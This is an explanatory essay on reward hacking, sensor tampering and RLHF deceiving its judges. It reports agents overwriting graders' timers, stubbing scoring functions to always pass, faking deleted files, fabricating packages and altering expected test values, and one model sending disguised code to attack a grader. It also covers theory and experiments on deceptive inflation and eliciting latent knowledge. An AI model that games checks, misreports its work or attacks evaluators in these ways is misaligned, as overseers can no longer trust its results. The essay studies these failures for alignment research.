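The best-known early case is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI described in 2017. The hand was supposed to grasp an object. People compared short video clips of its attempts, and training reinforced the movements they preferred. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera was working properly, but its single flat view made a hand in front of an object look much like a hand around it. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

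The robot in this case did not need to plan the staged appearance or represent a camera or a viewer. Movements that happened to look like a grasp received better ratings, training made such movements more frequent, and the process repeated.

### Altered timers

Language-model agents are a more complicated case because they write out their reasoning and can devise a method of tampering during a single task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had obtained impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up.

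One of the tasks, "Optimize a Kernel", asks for a fast version of a small computational routine. The evaluator uses a timer to measure how quickly the routine runs. METR found that in 6 of 24 runs (25%), the agent had either overwritten the grader's timer or copied the answer the grader had computed. Only overwriting the timer alters the sensor. When the agent copies the answer, the timer is still accurate, because the program does finish quickly, without doing the computation. METR's figure combines the two, so the rate of timer tampering alone could be anywhere up to 25%. The combined rate is also uncertain because there were so few runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 47%.

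In a transcript from another task, an agent that was supposed to build a system for solving Rust programming problems edited the scoring program. It replaced the function that judges solutions with a stub that always returns success. The first version failed because the scoring script expected a different type of function, so the agent diagnosed the error and rewrote the stub. Its "solver" then returned the same trivial kind of program for every problem, and the reported accuracy was always 100%.

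METR stresses that the models did not misunderstand their users, since they showed awareness that the behaviour was unwanted and disavowed cheating strategies when asked. That rules out ignorance but not a learned exploit, because a model can describe a rule correctly and still have a trained tendency to break it. The rewritten stub is better evidence of a goal about the score, because the agent worked out another way to get a false score when its first attempt failed. But this is evidence of such a goal during only one run, and is little evidence of whether the model would pursue scores in the same way on a different kind of task. The timer cases are known only as a count, so they do not support even that limited conclusion.

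### Placeholders for deleted documents

There is a clearer record of a smaller model's reasoning. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train TMAX-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. After training, the model succeeded 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of demanding command-line tasks.

One task was to process a folder of financial documents and extract the invoice values into a table. TMAX-9B accidentally deleted the documents. It searched for them, confirmed that they were gone, and noted that it could not complete the task properly without them. It then reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state" and decided to construct that state directly. It created placeholder files with the names of the missing documents and filled in the table with what it believed the values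 were from its earlier analysis.

The placeholders stage a scene and hide evidence, since a folder with the right file names conceals the deletion. They did not work, and the run scored zero. Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases in what they call a light check, and this was one of them. The other was a shortcut to the answer that involved no sensor. The model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the key from the program's internals. It described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted it anyway.

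The training data could have encouraged such behaviour. Before training, the researchers had another model review the 14,601 tasks they had generated, and it judged 76.4% to have tests too weak to ensure that an agent had done the work. They had the faulty tests rewritten and trained TMAX-9B on the repaired set, but they did not repeat the review, so some weak tests may have remained. The paper does not report how many times the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training produced the behaviour.

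TMAX-9B evidently reasoned about what the evaluator would see and acted accordingly. It is unlikely to have learned this exact response in training, because the situation arose from its own accident. So during the run it had something like a goal about observations. But it turned to faking only after it had destroyed the documents it needed to do the job, and a single run cannot show whether it would have chosen faking over doing the job while they still existed.

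### Invented software packages

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studies agents that install whatever a software project needs to run. These agents often treat passing tests as proof that the installation works. Matter built projects that depend on a package no agent could legitimately obtain, for example because it sits on a company's internal server. The tests could pass only if the agent fabricated the package or changed the tests, so he counted every pass as fabrication.

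In the first runs, the agents tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a local substitute that satisfied the tests without providing the original functions. Both existing systems that Matter examined mostly recorded this as success. Repo2Run only checks that the tests can be found and loaded. SetupX also accepted fabricated packages, even though it has additional AI agents that inspect the result and argue over suspected problems.

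SetupX responded more elaborately when Matter modified a real project by adding a test that checked a signature against a secret key found nowhere in the project. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. Then it invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match. The package staged a scene for the test by supplying a fake key, and changing the expected signature edited the scoring program.

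Developers often replace packages with stubs for testing, so an agent that wrote a stub and said so would not have deceived anyone. Matter therefore tested whether agents still fabricate packages when a rule forbids it. In SetupX, an agent using the model Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs without a rule and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit ban in the prompt. In the logs of two of these 15 runs, the agent mentioned the ban and then redescribed its next action. In one, it called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround" and created it in the same step. Matter cautions that such logs record what an agent wrote before acting, which may not be why it acted.

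He then built his own simpler agent to vary one thing at a time. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent fabricated the package.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names fabricated packages | 14 | 3 |
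| Policy that names them, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Ban in the system prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Ban in the system prompt, reporting tool, and run ends after a report | 0 | 0 |

These results are evidence against a fixed goal of making the tests pass. GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated the package in every run by default, but in none when a rule explicitly banned this and it had a way to report the problem. Qwen3.5-Plus was harder to stop. With the ban alone, it fabricated the package in 3 of 16 runs and continued to the 60-step limit in the other 13, never reporting failure. Emphasis in the prompt also affected the results. Repo2Run normally reminds its agent after every step to pass the tests, and with that reminder Qwen3.5-Plus still produced passing tests in 13 of 16 runs, despite the ban and a reporting tool. It did so in no runs after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder.

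In an earlier comparison, however, Matter told some agents only to report *whether* the tests passed, and they fabricated the package in 24 of 24 runs, as often as the others. A literal reading of an instruction to make the tests pass therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour. It is perhaps best described as a strong default that specific rules can override. The samples are small, with two impossible projects and two models in the main experiment, and Matter read only some of the logs.

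As a further control, Matter included a project that an agent could set up properly by following its documentation, and the agents did so in every graded run. This shows that they do not fabricate packages for no reason. But an agent that cared only about the test result would also have followed the documentation, since that was presumably the easiest way to make the tests pass. To distinguish such an agent from one that cared about setting up the project properly, an experimenter would have to offer an honest solution alongside a fake one that takes less effort.

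### Repairs that last until somebody looks

Carelessness can also create a false appearance. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks, each allowing an hour to repair a fault in a running online service, such as a chat application. They ran 3,000 trials with ten combinations of model and software. After the agent finished, hidden checks measured the service under continued traffic, restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again, and looked for damage to protected data.

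In 782 of the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues classified, the agent's change was in effect when it declared the repair complete but was lost after a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. An evaluator that checked only at that moment would have found the corrected setting in place. The hidden checks also guard against repairs that improve the readings by removing evidence of trouble, such as clearing an overloaded queue by discarding its requests or stopping errors by turning off the traffic that causes them.

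Most of the temporary repairs were probably honest mistakes. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues had an outside process restore a fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. The agent wrongly reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 trials, each time after a check that had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. It was overconfident because it relied on an unrepresentative observation, which doesn't demonstrate a goal about observations or a learned exploit.

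Some agents may have known that their repairs would not last, but it is hard to tell which. Fu and colleagues had four AI models judge the transcripts, with a category for deliberate exploits that included knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a durable repair. Of the 2,272 trials that all four scored, two judges put none in that category, one put 1.0%, and the fourth put 3.2%. The share of trials they flagged in any way, including for milder suspicions, varied far more, from 15% to 68%. Because the judges disagreed so much, the transcripts do not give a reliable rate of intentional deception.

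An incident during the benchmark's development was less ambiguous. While working on an early version of a task, Claude Opus 5 wrote code, disguised it as ordinary data and sent it to the grading machine, which executed it. The researchers had mistakenly left out the required submission criteria, and the agent attacked the grader instead of completing the task. An attack with so many steps, tailored to one machine, is hard to explain as a habit from training. Because it targeted the evaluator itself, it belongs with the edited scoring programs rather than with the tampered sensors.

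### Whether one goal lies behind the cases

If a model had a stable goal of obtaining high scores, how often it cheats in one setting should predict how often it cheats in others. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and had software record when a model used one. A model could read a hidden file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions, or insert text into what its opponent saw. Most of these give the model an answer or an advantage without falsifying an observation, so the results bear on sensor tampering only indirectly.

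The models behaved inconsistently across settings. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56% of the relevant trials but never tampered with its opponent's text. GLM-5.1 read the hidden solution in 10% of trials and its opponent's instructions in 60%. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of trials. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. This fits a collection of separate habits better than one general goal, but it is not decisive. A model with a general goal would also show uneven rates if it failed to notice some opportunities or had been trained to avoid some of them.

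For most models and games, cheating became more frequent as the games became harder. The same pattern appears in the agent cases, where TMAX-9B had lost its documents and Matter's agents could not obtain their package. In runs of ten word games where the models remembered earlier games, three models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A goal about scores would explain this repetition, but so would the fact that reading the file takes almost no effort once the model knows where it is.

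## When the sensor is a person's judgement

The people who rated the simulated robot hand had a working camera but still drew the wrong conclusion. When a person evaluates, the score depends on what they observe and what they infer from it.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns such judgements into a training signal. In its basic form, people choose which of two samples of a system's behaviour they prefer. A reward model learns to give each sample a score that predicts these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores higher. Developers have used RLHF or variants of it to fine-tune ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

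### Training on what the judge believes

Theorists often model the judge as noisy but unbiased. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the *return*, the total value that the judge places on a sequence of states $\vec s$. The judge then prefers $\vec s$ to $\vec s'$ with probability

$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent the judge is. If $\beta = 1$ and one sample is worth 2 more than the other, the judge picks the better one about 88% of the time. Choice frequencies therefore reveal the difference in return between any two samples. With enough comparisons, an algorithm can recover $G$ up to an added constant, which has no effect on which behaviour is best. Random mistakes by the judge do no lasting harm.

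This reasoning assumes that the judge sees the states. People who rate a chatbot's answer usually don't see the web pages that it read, and nobody checks every line of a long log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in that situation. Their judge receives only observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about which states produced them. The judge then compares samples by their expected return under that belief, while the training algorithm treats the choices as if the judge had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm ends up with the return function

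$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s')$$

where $O(\vec s)$ stands for the observations that $\vec s$ produces. Training then maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under the policy $\pi$, when people want it to maximize $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$. This is the observation-based objective again, with a person's estimate as the score. The reward model has learned what a person would conclude, which makes it a human simulator in the terminology of Christiano and colleagues.

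The household example shows where the gap between the two comes from. Suppose the resident's daughter sees only the camera's verdict and assumes the assistant is providing honest care. She estimates the probability that her mother is well at 0.98 after a "well" verdict and at 0.36 after a "not well" verdict. Under honest care, her estimates average 0.90, which matches the true probability. If the assistant dresses up the scene, they average 0.94, but the true probability is 0.40. If it replays old footage, they average 0.97, but the true probability is 0.30.

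The daughter reasons correctly from a false assumption about what the assistant is doing. If she knew about the replay, she would ignore the verdict and estimate 0.30. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$. They call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so a judge would have to keep revising their assumptions about it.

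### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* of a sequence of states as

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big)$$

$$E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

and write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any given sequence, so subtracting the second from the first gives $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over the policy then gives

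$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it looks better because the judge is more wrong. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower $J$, because it gives up too much to correct the judge's pessimism. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

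Their Theorem 4.5 applies these definitions to ordinary RLHF, assuming deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons. If a policy $\pi^*$ is truly optimal but does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from the assumption that $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, which makes the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ larger for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$. That difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must have more overestimation error or less underestimation error than $\pi^*$. More overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

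The definitions don't refer to intentions, so even the robot hand could count as deceptive inflation. The theorem also doesn't establish how much value people lose, or whether the best-looking policy differs from the best one in a particular case. A good policy can also mislead the judge. In some of Lang and colleagues' small examples, the optimal policy looks better than it is, while in others a poor policy looks worse than it is.

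A judge cannot always compensate by answering differently. In another of the paper's examples, no pattern of answers gives the system a reason to prefer the best action. There are three possible outcomes, and two look identical to the judge. The best action usually leads to the better of these two but occasionally leads to the third. RLHF has to give the two lookalikes the same score. If that score is higher than the third outcome's, the system chooses the action that leads to the worse lookalike, because that action never leads to the third outcome. If it is lower, the system aims for the third outcome.

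### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an assistant that installs software while a judge reads the log. The assistant first installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. It gets a reward of 1 for installing the drivers, plus 10 if the CUDA installation succeeds or minus 5 if it fails.

The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A success still appears in the log but a failure does not, so after a failure the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers. Because the judge dislikes concealment, a hidden failure carries a penalty of $5 + r$. Let $p$ be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA.

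| After installing the drivers | True value | Value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $1$ | $1 - q(5+r)$ |
| Install CUDA and log errors | $11 - 15(1-p)$ | $11 - 15(1-p)$ |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | $11 - (1-p)(15+r)$ | $11 - (1-p)\big(10 + q(5+r)\big)$ |

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the true values of the three options are 1, 3.5 and 3, so the assistant should install CUDA and log any errors. But to the judge they look worth −2, 3.5 and 4.5, so RLHF selects the option that discards errors.

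The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure costs 5. A silent one costs $q(5+r)$ in the judge's estimate, because the judge thinks that the assistant may simply have stopped. Discarding errors therefore looks better whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

For $r = 1$ the threshold is 0.83, so the judge would have to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. A judge with $r = 20$, who minds concealment much more, needs to be only 20% sure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of $q$ and $r$, and the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

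More suspicion doesn't always help, though. If $p$ is below one third, the assistant should stop rather than try to install CUDA. With $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, stopping has a true value of 1, but the judge values it at −4.4 because they suspect that the short log is a cover-up. Installing CUDA with logging has a true value of −2.5, and the judge values it correctly, so it looks like the best option. RLHF therefore causes overjustification, training the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

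No level of suspicion would fix this second case, because discarding errors always looks better than stopping, by $p\big(10 + q(5+r)\big)$. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success produces a better one. The judge can only influence which of the two wrong policies RLHF selects.

### Correcting for what the judge could see

If developers knew what the judge believed about each log, they could build those beliefs into the training. The algorithm would then look for a return function that explains the judge's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on the CUDA task and on a second one, in which the assistant installs Python and then optionally NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so it looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation succeeded,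 but the judge would rather not read it.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's reading of a silent log | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the judge's beliefs built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Install, log errors | Install, discard errors | Install, discard errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Silent success: 0.9 | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
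| NumPy, 0.5 | Silent success: 0.1 | Install quietly | Install with a detailed log | Install quietly |

The correction fixed three of the four cases. The conditions were ideal, since the judge was a formula and the algorithm received the judge's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. Even so, Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because their theory doesn't guarantee the right answer for either CUDA case.

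The reason is an ambiguity that no amount of this feedback can remove. Their Theorem 5.2 describes every return function $\tilde G$ that would lead the judge to make exactly the same choices as the true one:

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to the return that average to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes. The set $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the changes to the return that result from changing the rewards of individual states. A change in both sets has no effect on the feedback.

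The CUDA task allows such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. If the judge considers the two settings equally likely, we can add 100 to the reward for a success with errors discarded and subtract 100 from the reward for a success with errors logged. The judge would still value a success at 10 on average and make the same choices as before. But an assistant that learned the altered rewards would discard errors every time.

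In the NumPy task, feedback on other logs resolves the ambiguity. A silent success and stopping produce the same log, so the judge cannot distinguish them, and feedback on that log gives only a weighted average of their returns. However, the return for stopping is a sum of rewards for states that also occur in sequences whose logs the judge can interpret with certainty. Feedback on those logs determines the return for stopping, which together with the average determines the return for a silent success.

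Whether the correction works therefore depends on the task. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a wrong guess among the return functions that fit all the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but showing the judge the command that the assistant ran would settle the CUDA case. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

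Specifying the beliefs at all is a bigger obstacle outside toy examples. Nobody who watches a robot forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe the judge in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand has grasped the object. The judge forms an estimate $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ of how strongly each feature $\omega$ is present and gives the rating

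$$G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

where $R(\omega)$ is how much the judge likes the feature. If developers know that a judge took the hovering hand for a grasp, they can credit the approval to grasping and then reward real grasps.

The same ambiguity arises in a simpler form when a judge rates pictures of the elderly resident. Suppose the judge cares about whether the resident is fed and whether she is warm, but always believes either both or neither. The ratings then reveal only the combined value of food and warmth, so an assistant might infer that warmth has all the value and food has none. The ratings are sufficient when every combination of features that can really occur is a linear combination of the judge's possible beliefs about those features. Lang and Forré call a belief model that meets this condition *complete*.

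Developers don't have a list of a judge's features either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute will work if it is complete and a linear map can translate its features into the judge's in a way that respects the judge's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might serve, since researchers have had some success in mapping these linearly to concepts that people understand. The paper is purely theoretical, and this suggestion is its least certain part. The model would have to represent both what is in a scene and what a person would mistakenly believe about it.

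### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human judges rather than the formulas discussed so far. They applied a standard form of RLHF to two small language models of about seven billion parameters, then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after the training. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The judges had three minutes to evaluate each reading answer and ten for each program, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

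In every set-up, approval rose substantially while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often the judges were wrong overall and how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
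| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first set-up, the judges did worse than chance. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed the judges' own tests without being correct. This looks like deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF, since approval and overestimation both increased.

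The judges were limited mainly by time, since they had the whole passage and could run the programs. A judge with a full day might have caught many of the errors, so the figures do not apply to careful review. Haste is less likely to explain the flaws in the training signal. The ratings behind the first reward model came from people without a time limit, and training on those ratings still produced answers that misled people in a hurry.

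For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward after finding that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests themselves. It agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as the judges agreed with one another (0.63). The programming result therefore depends on a reward that the researchers designed to share people's weaknesses. The models were small and date from 2024, so the percentages are poor guides to current systems, but the incentive they illustrate doesn't depend on model size.

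### Asking the judge later

A person who can't tell whether advice is good when they receive it might be able to tell after seeing its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose delaying feedback until then. They argue that people giving ordinary feedback have to predict how things will turn out. The system's own words influence that prediction, so training rewards the system for making people too optimistic. If people rate the outcome instead, training no longer rewards the system for raising false expectations.

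Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them may be unethical. The method therefore uses a language model to simulate what a person would do after the conversation and what would happen next. A judge then rates the conversation in light of this simulated outcome. In most experiments, Liang and colleagues also used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the judge that supplied the training data.

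In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. One customer needed an 8K screen, which none of the products had. The chatbot that learned from immediate feedback said that two of them had one, while the chatbot that learned from hindsight said truthfully that none did. As training with immediate feedback continued, simulated satisfaction rose and the customers' true utility fell below zero.

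Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios with chatbots trained in one of the two ways. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
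| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people who rated the chatbots at the end of the conversation gave them almost the same score, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

The outcome in these experiments was easy to reveal. A buyer learned whether the product met the requirement, which was the fact the chatbot had an incentive to misstate. Many consequences take longer to appear or are harder to trace to their causes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture them.

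Hindsight also gives the judge a later observation, which may have the same weaknesses as the first. It helps with the screen because the chatbot cannot change the product after the sale. But the care assistant will still control the camera next week, so a judge who waits would see more replayed footage. A *simulated* outcome avoids that problem only if the simulation predicts what really happens to the resident and shows it to the judge.

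Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation are harmless in one respect, because the conversation isn't an input to the simulator, so nothing the chatbot says can directly improve the forecast. But the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates one product, training would reward the chatbot for recommending it.

### When a helpful assistant withholds information

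These failures all start with a system that pursues something other than what the person wants. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever reduce what that person can see. In their model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and each sees only part of the world.

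They define an action as *observation interference* if the assistant has another action that has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is at least as informative as another if a person could reproduce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing the state. A sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred one because anyone can blur the sharp one. The definition is narrower than input tampering in one way, since it excludes actions that also change the world in a useful way.

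A well-meaning assistant often has good reason to reveal more. Suppose it can install CUDA with a 50% chance of success, either silently or with logging. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation succeeded, which gives an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, the opposite of what RLHF encouraged in the earlier example.

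But Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which even this assistant has reason to interfere. One is when the assistant *knows something the person doesn't*. For example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software. If it cannot tell the person directly, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whichever one the person picks will work.

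The assistant may also interfere to *find out what the person wants*. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers of the same kind, and the assistant will later have to choose between that kind and another on the person's behalf. The assistant can learn which kind the person prefers by making one of the two computers look like the other kind. This deception may leave the person with a slightly worse computer today but help the assistant make better choices for them later.

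The third reason is that *people make mistakes when given too much information*. In one example, a command has two settings. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary states only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues model the person as more likely to err when the options are close in value, using the same formula as for the noisy judge. With $\beta = 1$, the expected value of the person's choice is about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. The summary does better because the person always treats the better setting as worth 4, its average value, whereas someone who has read the manual chooses carelessly when that setting is worth only 1.

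Emmons and colleagues state exact conditions under which the first two reasons disappear. If the assistant has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interfering actions. With messages, for instance, the assistant could leave the list of versions intact and say which ones work. If messages can go in both directions, the assistant also doesn't need to deceive the person to test their preferences. These results assume that the person plays optimally, so they do not cover the third reason.

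A small simulation shows the trade-off. The person chooses among five products, each with one quality that only the person sees and another that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products but cannot speak. When the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid made the outcome worse on average. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding another would have wasted too much of what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the decision itself.

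Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for most of this behaviour, because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant deletes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. In practice, people rarely know an assistant's strategy that well. An assistant that RLHF had trained to make its work look successful could produce the same short list by deleting the versions that would reveal its mistakes. A helpful assistant that can send explanations doesn't need to delete versions, at least when messages are easy to send and the person understands them, so deletions that continue anyway deserve more suspicion.

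## Why training on observations leaves the learned goal undetermined

Delayed feedback and better models of a judge's beliefs are both meant to improve what can be learned from a judge. People could instead consult the AI's own world model. The care assistant's model predicted both the resident's condition and the camera's verdict. If people could extract the prediction of the resident's condition, they could score plans by it and ignore the verdict. They would need a *readout*, a function that takes the world model's internal state and reports the quantity people care about. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, asked how developers could train a readout. They found that the obvious method could produce either of two very different readouts.

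### Two readouts for one vault

The AI in SmartVault, an imagined vault that holds a diamond, chooses plans based on the camera footage its predictor forecasts. Its search may find a plan that keeps the diamond safe or one that swaps the diamond for a fake.

If a plan involves tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, because it affects what the camera shows afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore picture the predictor as first inferring what will happen, then deriving the footage from that. They attach the readout to the first stage and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

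Training needs cases where people know the answer. A weak AI could operate the vault, so people could follow everything from the footage and the list of actions. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways people would notice at once. The hope is that the readout will still answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans nobody can follow.

Training could produce either of two readouts. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and converts them into an answer such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

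| Situation | Footage | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Hands, tape, then a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, unseen | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

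The training data can include the first three situations, but it cannot include the fourth with a correct label because the person labeling it would be fooled.

The tie between the two readouts follows from how training works. Let $z_i$ be the predictor's internal state in training case $i$, let $v_i$ and $a_i$ be the footage and the actions, and let $h(v,a)$ be the answer a person gives after seeing both. Training adjusts the readout $R$ to reduce the average loss

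$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(R(z_i),\, h(v_i,a_i)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is zero when the answer matches the label. The human simulator computes $h(v_i,a_i)$, so it matches every label as long as the predictor gets the footage right. The direct translator gives the true answer as long as the predictor represents the situation correctly, and in cases that people can check, the true answer and the label are the same. Both readouts therefore have a loss of zero, and the data gives training no reason to prefer either.

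Mistakes in the labels make training favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 100 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator's answers differ from those 100 labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label. More labels of the same kind would not help, as with the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found in human feedback.

A human simulator would be useless to the planner. Searching for plans that make this readout answer "yes" would again favour plans that fool people, which the readout was meant to expose.

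### More sensors and better-informed labels

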